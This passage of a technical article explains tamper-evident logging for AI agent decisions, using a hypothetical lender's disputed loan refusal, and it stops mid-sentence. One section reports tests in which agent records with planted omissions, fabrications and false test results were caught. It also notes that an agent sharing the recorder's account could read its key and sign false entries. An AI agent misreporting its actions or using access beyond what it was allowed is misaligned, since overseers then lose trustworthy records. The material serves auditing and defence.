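The Merkle tree can reveal a change to the last event because the recorder stores a hash of every event in a batch when the batch is complete. This covered the whole test log because its 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches. If a log stopped at 10,050 events, the last 50 would be outside any completed tree, and a change to the final event could go undetected, as in the bare chain, unless the recorder also sealed part-filled batches. An operator can shorten this exposure by using smaller batches or sealing each batch after a fixed time.

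The Merkle tree's 100% result also depends on the forger not changing the stored hashes. Zhang tested PunkGo similarly, by changing an event directly in the database, and the altered event no longer matched its hash in the tree. But Zhang accepts that anyone with full control of the machine could stop the program, edit the records and rebuild the tree, just as the lender's employee rebuilt the three-entry chain.

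A log can also be forged by forking it, which doesn't require altering a finished log. Suppose the lender's recorder produces a log in which the model recommends refusal because of the unpaid debt. The lender copies the entries before that one, records "low income" as the reason instead, and continues the copy as a second log. Both logs have correct links and correct trees, so an expert who receives only one can't detect the fork without seeing the other.

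The full system scored 100% on forks because the researchers had published the original log's roots and found that they differed from those of the fork, which they recorded separately. If the lender showed the "low income" log to the applicant and the "unpaid debt" log to its regulator, either could discover the fork by comparing their root with the other's, or with one the lender had lodged elsewhere before the dispute.

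## Proving the record to outsiders and finding missing entries

In May 2028 the applicant has no earlier root to compare with the lender's log. The lender holds the log and the signing keys, and it has a reason to edit the log. It could have kept two versions since 3 November 2026, one with "unpaid debt" and one with "low income", and copied every later entry, all about other customers, into both. Both versions would pass every check, so the lender's lawyers could choose between them in 2028. Even if the lender hadn't planned ahead, it could use its signing keys to build the second version that year.

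To rule this out, the court needs an anchor, which is a hash of the log as it stood in 2026. The lender must have lodged the hash that year somewhere the lender can't alter it. The anchor should show that the log existed by a certain date and that the lender didn't lodge a rival version, but some common methods show only the date.

| Method | What the lender lodges | Who holds it | Whom the court must trust | Can the lender keep two valid logs? |
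|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The log itself | A cloud company | The cloud company | Yes, by locking both |
| Signed digests | Nothing, because the cloud company writes the log | The lender, with the company's signature | The cloud company | No |
| Timestamping authority | A hash of the log | The lender, with the authority's signature | The authority's clock and key | Yes, by stamping both |
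| Transparency log with witnesses | The log's root and length | The log's operator and the witnesses | Most of the witnesses | Only under two names |
| Public blockchain | The log's root | Many independent computers | The blockchain's rules and continued operation | Only under two identities |

### Write-once storage and signed digests

Write-once storage blocks changes to a file until a set date. Amazon's version has two modes. In governance mode, users with special permission can still delete a locked file, according to AWS's *object lock*, so one of the lender's administrators might be able to. In compliance mode nobody can, including the root user, who otherwise controls the whole account. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* adds that nobody can shorten the retention period. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the entire account, according to KodeKloud's training notes,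 *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*. A lender that deleted its account would lose the evidence, but it would have trouble hiding the deletion from a court.

The lock protects whatever the lender uploads, from the moment of upload. The lender could lock both logs, or upload a new version under the same name while the old version stays in storage. The court's expert should therefore get a full list of locked files, versions and upload dates from Amazon instead of accepting the one file the lender hands over. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, where the organisation as a whole isn't under suspicion.

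Amazon's CloudTrail service records activity in a customer's cloud account and can also protect those records with signed digests. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how CloudTrail can hash each log file and produce an hourly digest file that lists the hashes. CloudTrail signs the digest with a key that the customer doesn't have. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, so deleting a digest from the middle of the chain breaks it.

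CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, so the lender can't delete a busy hour's files and claim that nothing happened. But if it switches the feature off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January, no digest will ever cover the log files delivered in between. An expert would notice the gap, because the first digest after the restart has empty fields where it should refer to the previous one. A mistake in the storage permissions can also stop delivery, so the cause may be innocent. Someone also has to run the check, because switching the feature on doesn't validate anything.

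CloudTrail could show who changed permissions on the storage holding the loan records, but not what the model recommended. If the lender copied CloudTrail's design for its own decision records, it would sign its own digests, which would bring back the original problem.

### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority certifies that some data existed by a given time. The lender sends it a hash of the log, so the authority never sees the log itself. The authority returns a token containing the hash and the time, signed with the authority's key. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001) requires the lender to check that the token names the right authority and contains the right hash. The lender must also check either the time or a nonce, a large random number that it put in the request, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

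Racioppi plans to seal his log's checkpoints with such tokens, and later with qualified timestamps from providers recognised under EU law. The law presumes that data with a qualified timestamp is intact, so anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence.

A timestamp token from November 2026 would be good evidence that the lender didn't invent the log in 2028. It wouldn't rule out that the lender has kept two conflicting logs since 2026, because the authority will stamp the hashes of both without knowing that the logs conflict.

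### Witnesses

A witness is an outside party that stores anchors and checks that each new one extends the last. It needs to keep only the record count and the latest hash, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source recorder for AI agents.

Suppose the lender's two logs share their first six entries and differ from the seventh onward. The witness already has the root for the six shared entries. The lender sends it the first log's eight-entry root, with a consistency proof linking the two roots. The proof is valid, so the witness signs and stores the new root. If the lender then sends the second log's root, no valid proof can connect it with the eight-entry root, so the witness refuses to sign.

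One witness might be careless or dishonest, so a court could require signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting roots would then need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both, and its two signatures would prove its misconduct.

A witness run by the lender would not convince outsiders. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recorder in the article, plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service. The operators would presumably pay for it, much as companies pay their own auditors. This potential conflict of interest is another reason to want several witnesses.

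Transparency logs are public, append-only Merkle trees. The best-known ones belong to Certificate Transparency, the system for website certificates. The organisation that runs such a log could show different roots to different people. Zhang notes that Certificate Transparency relies on outside parties comparing the roots they have received, a practice called gossip. PunkGo, Zhang's own recorder, can export its roots for this purpose but doesn't yet have a way to compare them. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) uses logs with roots signed by several witnesses, so users don't have to find one another to compare roots.

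The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group is standardising signed statements and receipts for transparency logs. According to Figuera, none of the group's drafts covered AI agents' tool calls as of May 2026. A lender could adapt the framework but would have to define for itself what each statement contains.

Witnesses also can't stop the lender from registering two logs under two names, each with a clean history, so the court has to know which name the lender used for loan decisions.

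### What a blockchain anchor costs

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers store and extend together, so no single company can rewrite it. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built groups events into batches and computes a Merkle root Mₜ for each batch t. It then lodges

Rₜ = hash(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

where Rₜ₋₁ is the value from the previous batch. A small program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, stores this 32-byte value with the sender's address, the batch number and the time. None of the loan data leaves the lender. If the lender later removed a whole batch, the next value would no longer fit.

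Users of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, pay for computing work in units called gas. The researchers lodged 100 anchors on a test network and measured an average of 91,800 gas for each. They then assumed a price of $2,500 for one ether, Ethereum's currency, and 30 billionths of an ether per unit of gas. One anchor on Ethereum would cost

91,800 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 = $6.885.

They also estimated the cost on a secondary chain, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. One anchor there would cost about a quarter of a cent, assuming a price of 0.01 billionths of an ether per unit of gas. Recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 takes 1,000 anchors, which would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on the secondary chain. Only the amount of gas used was measured, and prices vary widely. The Ethereum cost would be $689 at a tenth of the assumed gas price.

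Larger batches cost less but leave entries exposed for longer, because the lender can rewrite anything it hasn't yet anchored. The researchers calculated this exposure for an agent that produces one event per second:

| Events per batch | Time before anchoring | Anchors for 100,000 events | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
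| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

Halving the exposure doubles the cost. Batches would take much longer to fill for the lender, whose 50,000 applications a year produce about 500,000 events, or one every 63 seconds. At that rate, a batch of 100 would take an hour and three quarters. The lender would do better to anchor at fixed intervals. Anchoring every ten minutes would cost about $120 a year on the secondary chain and about $360,000 on Ethereum.

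For this applicant, even one anchor a day would probably be enough, because nobody at the lender knew on 3 November that she would sue. But when an agent deletes a live database, the staff know within minutes that the log will matter, so they might want to change the entries from the last few minutes before the anchor. An operator can also delay an anchor on purpose, and outsiders will notice only if somebody is watching for late ones.

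### Whether a blockchain removes the need for prior agreement

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options and conclude that only a public blockchain works without the parties agreeing in advance on whom to trust. A timestamp, for example, requires both sides to accept the authority that signed it. A public blockchain would therefore be an advantage for the applicant, who never had a chance to negotiate with the lender about its records.

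But the researchers acknowledge that the parties still have to know which smart contract and which sender to treat as valid. If the lender records two values for the same batch under one identity, the earlier value stands and the later is evidence of misconduct. If it uses a separate identity for each log, neither history shows a conflict. The lender therefore has to announce its contract and identity before any dispute, to someone who will keep a record of them, such as its regulator.

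The parties also need a separate arrangement for storing and disclosing the evidence. The court's expert needs the decision record, its inclusion proof and, if the record is encrypted, the key. The blockchain holds none of these, and if the lender has lost them, the anchor proves only that a log existed.

The comparison also slightly understates the case for timestamps. The applicant never agreed to a timestamping authority either, but an EU court could still rely on a qualified timestamp because the law already establishes which authorities to trust. The remaining advantage of a blockchain is that the anchor doesn't depend on one organisation staying honest and in business. Secondary chains weaken this advantage somewhat, since many rely on a single operator to order transactions. That operator could delay an anchor, though users can usually avoid the delay by submitting the transaction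 directly through Ethereum.

The lender could anchor a single decision much more simply by printing the hash of the decision record on the refusal letter. The applicant would then hold the anchor herself, and the lender could no longer switch to another version of the record. She would have to keep the letter, and the hash would cover only what the lender had recorded by the time it sent the letter.

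### Recording every call

Neither an anchor nor a hash chain can reveal an action that nobody recorded. The operator can reduce omissions by routing every tool call through the recorder. Racioppi describes a program in this position that uses a cryptographic key to prove its identity to the tools, so that they can reject calls from anything else.

This protects only the tools that make the check, so an agent with open internet access could use some other service. Dai and colleagues prevented this in 84 test runs by giving each agent a network whose only exit was their logging program, and no outside connection succeeded.

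The program logged everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and a second part logged the processes the software started and the files it changed. The researchers then compared this independent log with the agent's own record. Items found only in the independent log were omissions, and items found only in the agent's record were fabrications or rewrites. The comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also detected all 28 falsified records that had passed their own hash-chain checks.

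The comparison rules first needed tuning. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the exemptions the researchers had named in advance left 37 false alarms, most of them from one harmless condition. The researchers then read the records and wrote further exemptions, which reduced the false alarms to one. An operator with a new kind of agent should expect to do similar tuning.

Whether a log exposes a false result also depends on what the recorder observes. In another test, the researchers changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, so it agreed with the record. The process log exposed all 11 false results because it included the test program's own failure code. In the loan case, the lender's software could similarly add a debt to the credit report before sending it to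 the model. Even a perfect log of the model's input would include that debt, and only the bureau's version would show that the software had added it.

If the agent can run commands under the same user account as the recorder, it may be able to read the signing key and sign false entries. To prevent this, the recorder should run under a different account or on another machine, or keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. These measures don't stop the lender from forging entries, because it controls the account, the machine and the device.

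Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three offer a partial remedy by keeping an append-only log, though their own software writes it. The other 13 keep no such log.

### Attested hardware

Special hardware could give outsiders some assurance about a recorder that the lender runs. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The processor produces a signed hash of the program loaded there, called an attestation. The court's expert could compare that hash with the hash of a published version of the recorder.

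Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the court would then rely less on the lender's word that it hadn't switched off or modified the recorder. It would instead rely on the processor's maker and on the secrecy of the attestation key. The agent's tools would also have to refuse calls from any program except the recorder, because even an attested recorder can't record calls that bypass it.

The two recorders that might use this don't do so yet. Bindschaedler's team and Zhang both list it as future work, and neither has measured how much overhead it would add.

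### Receipts from the receiving service

The credit bureau knows that the lender's agent asked for a report, whatever the lender's log contains. Figuera proposes that services like the bureau sign a receipt for every call, in a system called Sello. In the loan case it would work like this:

1. The lender's agent sends the bureau its request with a signed token, which authorises the request and contains the lender's public encryption key.
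2. The bureau checks the token, answers the request, and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply.
3. The bureau encrypts the receipt with the lender's public key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log.

Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however long the credit report is, because it contains only hashes of the data. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Figuera made these measurements on a laptop with a simulated transparency log, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real log. But the bureau wouldn't have to delay its answer, since it could submit the receipt after answering.

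The lender can't forge a receipt without the bureau's signing key. Someone who stole that key could backdate a new receipt, so Sello uses the time the transparency log added the receipt to decide whether a cancelled key was still valid.

The design suits an agent's owner who distrusts the company running the agent. Here the lender both owns and runs the agent, so the applicant benefits less. Only the lender's private key can decrypt the receipts, so if the lender loses it, nobody can read them. A court could still order the lender to hand over its token. Each receipt is publicly labelled with a hash of that token, so the expert could use the token to find the receipts in the log, count them, and ask the lender to decrypt them.

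She couldn't be sure of finding every receipt. If the log's operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten will still pass every check. To guard against this, she could download the whole log and search it herself, or services could record each receipt in several logs. Figuera also suggests that log operators sign a statement that their answer is complete. None of this helps if the agent used a service that doesn't issue receipts, or if the service colluded with the lender.

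At present that means every service, since none had adopted Sello by May 2026, according to Figuera. Services would have to do the work of issuing receipts, while other people would benefit. A legal requirement or pressure from large customers might lead services to adopt Sello.

### Reconciling 1,204 calls with 1,201 entries

Many outside companies already keep records of the calls they receive, even if they don't issue signed receipts. Reconciliation compares those records with the operator's log, item by item.

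Suppose the lender also has an agent that pays out approved loans. For November 2026, its payment processor lists 1,204 calls, and the lender's log lists 1,201. The difference of three between the totals doesn't show how many entries are missing. An auditor matches the two lists using the unique request key that the agent sent with each payment, and finds 1,199 pairs. That leaves five processor calls with no match in the log and two log entries with no match at the processor.

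| Unmatched item | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Processor call A | The log has this payment under 1 December, because the two clocks differ by three seconds |
| Processor call B | The network software sent one request twice, and the processor paid once |
| Processor call C | The agent made the payment, but the lender lost the entry when it switched to a backup machine |
| Processor call D | An employee made the payment by hand with the agent's login |
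| Processor call E | Nobody can explain it |
| Log entry F | The server failed before the request left |
| Log entry G | The log lists a completed payment that the processor never received |

If the auditor had compared only the totals, the two extra log entries would have hidden two of the five unmatched calls. Entry G might be the most serious item, and a search for only missing entries would not have found it. The auditor should also compare the amount and recipient in each of the 1,199 pairs, since two records can share a key and still differ in those details.

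Nian and colleagues define an action coverage rate, which measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Before any explanations, the lender's rate is 1,199 out of 1,204, or 99.6%. A rate this high still doesn't help a customer whose payment is one of the five missing from the record.

Zhao proves that refuting a claim requires different evidence from supporting it. If the lender claims to log every payment its agent makes, call C alone refutes that claim. But even a perfect match wouldn't establish the claim unless every payment had to go through this processor. If the agent could also use a second processor, the auditor would need that company's list too. Call E doesn't refute the claim unless somebody shows that the agent made it. The processor may be able to help if it recorded which machine or program sent the request.

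Reconciliation can also expose a problem with an existing entry. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email, which makes it look as if a person approved it. The firm's policy requires a permission from its authorisation server, but that server's complete log contains none for the email. The confirmation came from the agent's own chat window, so the email broke the policy.

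Zhao treats a server as independent if a different team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable when the firm is checking its own agent. But the applicant is in dispute with the whole firm, so records from the lender's other departments give her much weaker protection. She needs records from companies that the lender doesn't control. OpenAI's stored copy of the exchange would have been such a record if it had lasted until 2028. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls from their tests, and every one matched their independent log byte for byte.

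The payment processor can't help with a refusal, because no money moved, but the credit bureau might. A person's own credit file commonly lists which lenders have requested it and when. If the applicant's file shows two requests from this lender on 3 November and the lender's log shows only one, the court has good reason to ask what the second report contained, even if the lender anchored its log well.

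## Keeping records for years and deleting personal data

An anchor or a credit bureau's list of requests can reveal a change to the lender's file, but neither can replace the file if the lender deletes it. By May 2028 the lender will have had 18 months to do so. Some laws set a minimum time for keeping such records, while others forbid keeping personal data longer than necessary.

### What the AI Act requires

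High-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Many systems that assess people's credit count as high-risk. The logs must help with spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring by the organisation that uses it.

The EU AI Act's purposes for logging do not include settling a dispute with one applicant, so a lender could perhaps comply with a log of times, errors and outcomes that left out the credit report. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people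 who verified the result.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, operators, which the Act calls deployers, must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the system's provider, a term that also covers a company that builds a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that wrote its own loan software around OpenAI's model may therefore have both sets of duties.

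Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so neither requires the lender to keep a log that exists only on OpenAI's servers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation those rules call for, which may mean keeping them for longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | The lender refuses the loan |
| 3 May 2027 | A six-month retention period would end |
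| 2 December 2027 | The Act's duties for credit assessment begin |
| May 2028 | The applicant goes to court |

The duty does not help the applicant because it begins 13 months after her refusal. Even if it had applied, the six-month minimum would have run out a year before she sued.

Under the original timetable, the duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, three months before the refusal. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems already in service before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could keep its 2026 system outside the rules by not changing it. In practice it has to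 replace the model every year or two, and lawyers could argue over whether that counts as a significant change.

### What the law and the draft standards leave open

The Act prescribes no log format and doesn't require logs to reveal tampering. A log that somebody could have altered unnoticed can still have value as evidence, because courts regularly accept ordinary business records and then decide how much weight to give them. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a tool that signs logs, overstates the problem by arguing that such a log has none. But the lender would find it harder to defend the log against a specific accusation of tampering.

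Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and connects it to the Act. If the EU formally cites a European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Neither standard was finished as of 5 June 2026, when ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

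An earlier draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for a vote leaves the important choices to the organisation. The organisation must identify its own integrity and confidentiality requirements, and document its retention policy and what happens when the log's memory fills up. The draft lists checking the data for tampering among the things that logging "can include". VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, reports that under the same draft only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage, with secure backups. An outsider, such as the applicant's expert, may have access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them afterwards.

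The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on retention, log protection and privacy. The draft could still change, so a lender that builds its recorder around it may have to alter the recorder later.

American securities law is more specific. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of stockbrokers, who generally have to keep them for three or six years, depending on the type. Brokers that stored records electronically used to need write-once storage, but since 2023 they have been able to use a system with a full audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must also be able to recreate the original record. The rule doesn't apply to consumer loans, and it requires neither a hash chain nor an outside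 anchor, but it shows that a law can require recoverable originals without specifying one technology.

### The duty to delete

By contrast, the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR doesn't set a number of years, so the lender has to choose a period and justify it.

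The time limit for bringing a claim is a common basis for that choice. If German law applies, the ordinary limit is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant knew, or should have known, of the facts. For a refusal in November 2026, the period would end on 31 December 2029 at the earliest. A lender that planned to defend itself against such claims would have good reason to keep the file until then, and the applicant's case in May 2028 would be well within the period.

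People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The GDPR lets the organisation refuse where EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or where the data is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the applicant asked for erasure in January 2027 and the lender expected a lawsuit, it could probably refuse. If she had not yet thought of suing, the erasure she asked for might destroy her best evidence for a later claim.

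She also has the right to ask for a copy of her personal data while the lender still has it, which would give her the November 2026 credit report. If the lender no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can ask the lender to restrict its use of the data instead of deleting it.

The disputed debt raises another problem, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. After the credit bureau removes the debt, the lender should remove it from the file its staff use for new decisions. The decision record still has to show what the model received, so the lender can keep the old report there and attach a dated correction. The entry may also identify the person who really owed the money, who could then have rights over part of the applicant's evidence.

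### The order to keep deleted chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine what ChatGPT had produced and feared that OpenAI was losing evidence whenever it deleted a conversation. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

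The order covered conversations that users had deleted and text that businesses had sent through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI, it did not cover the enterprise version of ChatGPT or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June. A lender that had told its customers OpenAI normally deleted their data within 30 days would have been wrong for most of that summer, through no action of its own.

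The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so OpenAI couldn't use it to justify keeping European users' conversations under an American order. OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exception for legal claims instead, and it is doubtful that this justified keeping millions of unrelated conversations.

The two sides agreed to end the general duty, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. It released OpenAI from preserving new logs as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the order. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

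The order came 17 months after the lawsuit began, and it couldn't bring back anything OpenAI had deleted in the meantime. An order against the lender in May 2028 would have the same limitation. Operators therefore use a legal hold, an instruction that suspends deletion of particular records as soon as a dispute looks likely. A complaint letter from the applicant in early 2027 should have been enough to put a hold on her file. The deletion software has to check for holds, or an automatic job may delete the file while the lender's lawyers are still discussing it.

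### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Suppose nobody sues, and at the start of 2030 the lender has to delete the applicant's data. If the text "model recommends refusal: unpaid debt" is inside an entry of the hash chain, deleting it makes that entry fail its check, so the deletion would look the same as tampering. If the lender rebuilt the chain from that point, it would no longer match any anchor lodged since that entry.

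The lender can avoid this by keeping the content outside the chain:

1. The recorder encrypts the content of each record under that record's own key and puts the result in a separate store.
2. It writes a hash of the content into the chain, along with a few details such as the time.
3. It keeps the keys in a third place, from which it can delete them.
4. To erase a record, it destroys the key and adds an entry to the chain with the date, the reason and the person who approved it.

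The chain still passes every check because the hash remains, and the proofs for other customers' records still work. Copies of the encrypted content may survive on backup disks or in write-once storage that nobody can erase before 2033, but they are unreadable without the key. The keys must not be kept in the write-once storage.

The details left in the chain can identify people too. Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder, which stores its content in this way, leaves the tool's name, the time, the recorder's identity and an event number unencrypted. If the lender built the event number from the applicant's name or application number, that information would still be in the log after the erasure. The researchers say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the operator's retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

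Separate keys also interfere with storing each piece of text only once. If 50,000 records share one copy of the lending policy, the recorder can't encrypt that copy under 50,000 different keys. It should encrypt shared documents that contain no personal data under a common key, and the application form, the credit report and the model's reply under the applicant's own key.

An operator that can erase personal data quickly can erase evidence just as quickly. If an employee destroyed the key to an embarrassing record, the record would become unreadable but the chain would still be valid. This is harder to hide if the program that destroys keys always adds an entry about the erasure. A lender could also require a second person to approve each erasure, or give an independent party a copy of the keys and a duty to destroy them on schedule.

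### Keys that can be derived again

The flight recorder's keys contain a trap. It doesn't generate a random key for each event. It derives them all from one master secret, using a function called HKDF that always gives the same key for the same secret and label:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

Like Schneier and Kelsey's method, this lets the lender give a court's expert only the keys to the applicant's events. If the expert obtained the batch key, perhaps through a subpoena, she could read all 100 events in the batch, which would cover about ten applicants at ten events per application.

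Suppose the lender destroys one event key. The event number is still in the log, so anyone with the batch key can run the function again and recover the event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn about this and say that the operator has to deal with the batch key as well. But by their formula, anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key too, because batch numbers are not secret. Destroying the master secret as well would make the event unreadable, along with every other event the lender had recorded.

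The lender could fix this by computing the keys for all the other events, saving them individually, and then destroying the batch keys and the master secret. Each key is 32 bytes, so the keys for a year's 500,000 events would take 16 megabytes. Because the keys need so little storage, it is simpler to generate an independent random key for each record from the start.

An operator with far more events can still derive its keys if it arranges them in a tree. A secret at the top produces two secrets, each of those produces two more, and the bottom row contains the event keys. To erase one event, the operator destroys every secret on the path from the top down to that event's key, including the key itself, and keeps the other secret from each pair along the path. For 500,000 events, this leaves 19 secrets, from which a program can derive every key except the destroyed one.

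### Hashes that anyone can guess

Some operators assume that a hash of personal data is anonymous, but trial and error can reveal more than a one-word answer such as "refuse". A nine-digit identity number has only

10⁹ = 1,000,000,000

possible values. A program that computes five million hashes a second would try them all in 200 seconds, and a good graphics card would need less than a second.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, generally treats hashed personal data as still personal. It took this position in guidelines on blockchains that it put out for consultation in April 2025. It also advised operators not to store personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with data protection principles.

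Whole records are harder to guess than identity numbers, but many are still short. The flight recorder keeps a hash of each event's original content in the log, and the paper doesn't mention adding random data to the content before hashing it. Suppose an erased event contained only an application number, the word "refuse" or "approve", and an amount. With 50,000 applications, two outcomes and 500 likely amounts, there are 50 million combinations. The same program could try them all in ten seconds, so the event's content could be recovered even after the lender destroyed the key.

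The remedy is to join a long random value r to the content before hashing it:

stored hash = hash(r, content)

If r is 32 bytes long, nobody can try all its values. The recorder encrypts r together with the content, so destroying the key makes both unreadable. To prove what the record contained before then, the lender reveals r and the content, and the expert recomputes the hash. The value r has to be secret. Websites commonly add a random value called a salt to each password before hashing it, so that attackers can't prepare a single table of hashes that works for all accounts, and they store the salts alongside the hashes. If r were stored that way, an attacker who could read it could still try a billion identity numbers with it.

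Hashing the encrypted content would also prevent guessing, but with some widely used encryption methods, including AES-GCM, someone can deliberately construct one encrypted file that opens as two different texts under two different keys. The lender could then show "low income" to the applicant and "unpaid debt" to its regulator, both from the same sealed entry. Hashing the original content together with r prevents this.

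Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who has it. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that data whose identifying details have been replaced is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The lender can link the hash to the applicant as long as it has the record, but a witness that receives only the root of a large Merkle tree has practically no way to identify anyone.

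### Signatures and hash functions that weaken

A signature from 2026 can fail a check in 2036 even if nobody has changed the record. The certificate that ties a public key to its owner expires, often within a few years. After that, a checking program may reject the signature unless there is proof that it existed while the certificate was valid. The lender should also save the 2026 list of cancelled certificates with the record, because the company that issued the certificate may stop publishing it.

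Hash functions weaken as researchers find better attacks. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a function that had once been standard. This kind of attack requires preparing both files together, so a forger can't use it to match a file that somebody else has already hashed. But the lender writes its own records, so it could prepare two versions of a record with the same hash.

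A timestamp from an outside authority proves that a signature existed by a certain date. The timestamp depends on a certificate and a hash function, so the operator has to renew it before either fails. RFC 4998 (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an internet standard for long-term evidence, describes how to do this.

Suppose the lender collects its 2026 records into a Merkle tree and gets a timestamp on the root from an authority whose certificate expires in 2031. In 2030 the lender asks for a new timestamp that covers the old one. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed before anyone could have forged it. The lender can repeat this every few years without opening the records.

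If the hash function itself is weakening, a new timestamp isn't enough, because a forger might soon be able to find another record with the same hash. The lender has to hash every record again with a stronger function, combine the results with the earlier timestamps, build a new tree and get a timestamp on its root. Rehashing requires the original content, so the program needs the record keys. At 40 kilobytes for each of 50,000 applications a year, ten years of requests come to about 20 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in a minute or so. The greater danger is that nobody at the lender remembers to do it in time. The lender can't rehash erased records, but they have no content left to prove.

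Quantum computers may force a renewal for every operator at once. Someone with a large enough one could work out the secret key behind most of today's digital signatures from the public key, then sign a forged record dated 2026. Nobody has built such a machine. In August 2024, the American standards agency NIST published FIPS 204, which defines a replacement signature method called ML-DSA that researchers believe would resist this attack. A medium-strength ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type. Signing each of 500,000 events a year would take about 1.7 gigabytes, but signing one root for every hundred events would take about 17 megabytes.

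Old signatures stay useful if the lender covers them with a quantum-resistant timestamp before quantum computers can forge signatures. Quantum computers could also undo erasure that relies on destroying a record's key. If the lender once sent the key to a backup service under ordinary public-key encryption, and that message still exists, a quantum computer might recover the key decades after the lender destroyed its own copy.

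### Formats, software and restore tests

A record can pass every cryptographic check and still be unreadable because the program that opens it no longer exists. The lender's picture of the loan officer's screen might be in a format that only one monitoring company's software can display. Format migration means converting such files to a format that current software can read. As with converted model weights, the lender should record the hashes of both versions and the program used to convert the file. It should also keep the original, so that an expert who doubts the new version can at least verify the old one.

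The software that checks the records also needs to be preserved. Two programs can build a Merkle tree from the same three entries and get different roots, because one repeats the last hash to make an even number and the other doesn't. Unless somebody archives the exact rules for building the tree with the records, an expert in 2036 may mistake a genuine log for a forged one.

Backups also need testing, because a copy that has never been restored may not work. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its live database. The regular database backups had been failing because they ran with the wrong version of the backup program, and the warning emails had not reached the staff. GitLab restored the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, and lost the changes made since.

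For decision records, a useful restore test starts on a clean machine with no access to the live system. Staff pick some records at random, decrypt them, reassemble the full requests and check them against an old anchor. If 1% of the records are damaged, a test of 100 has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

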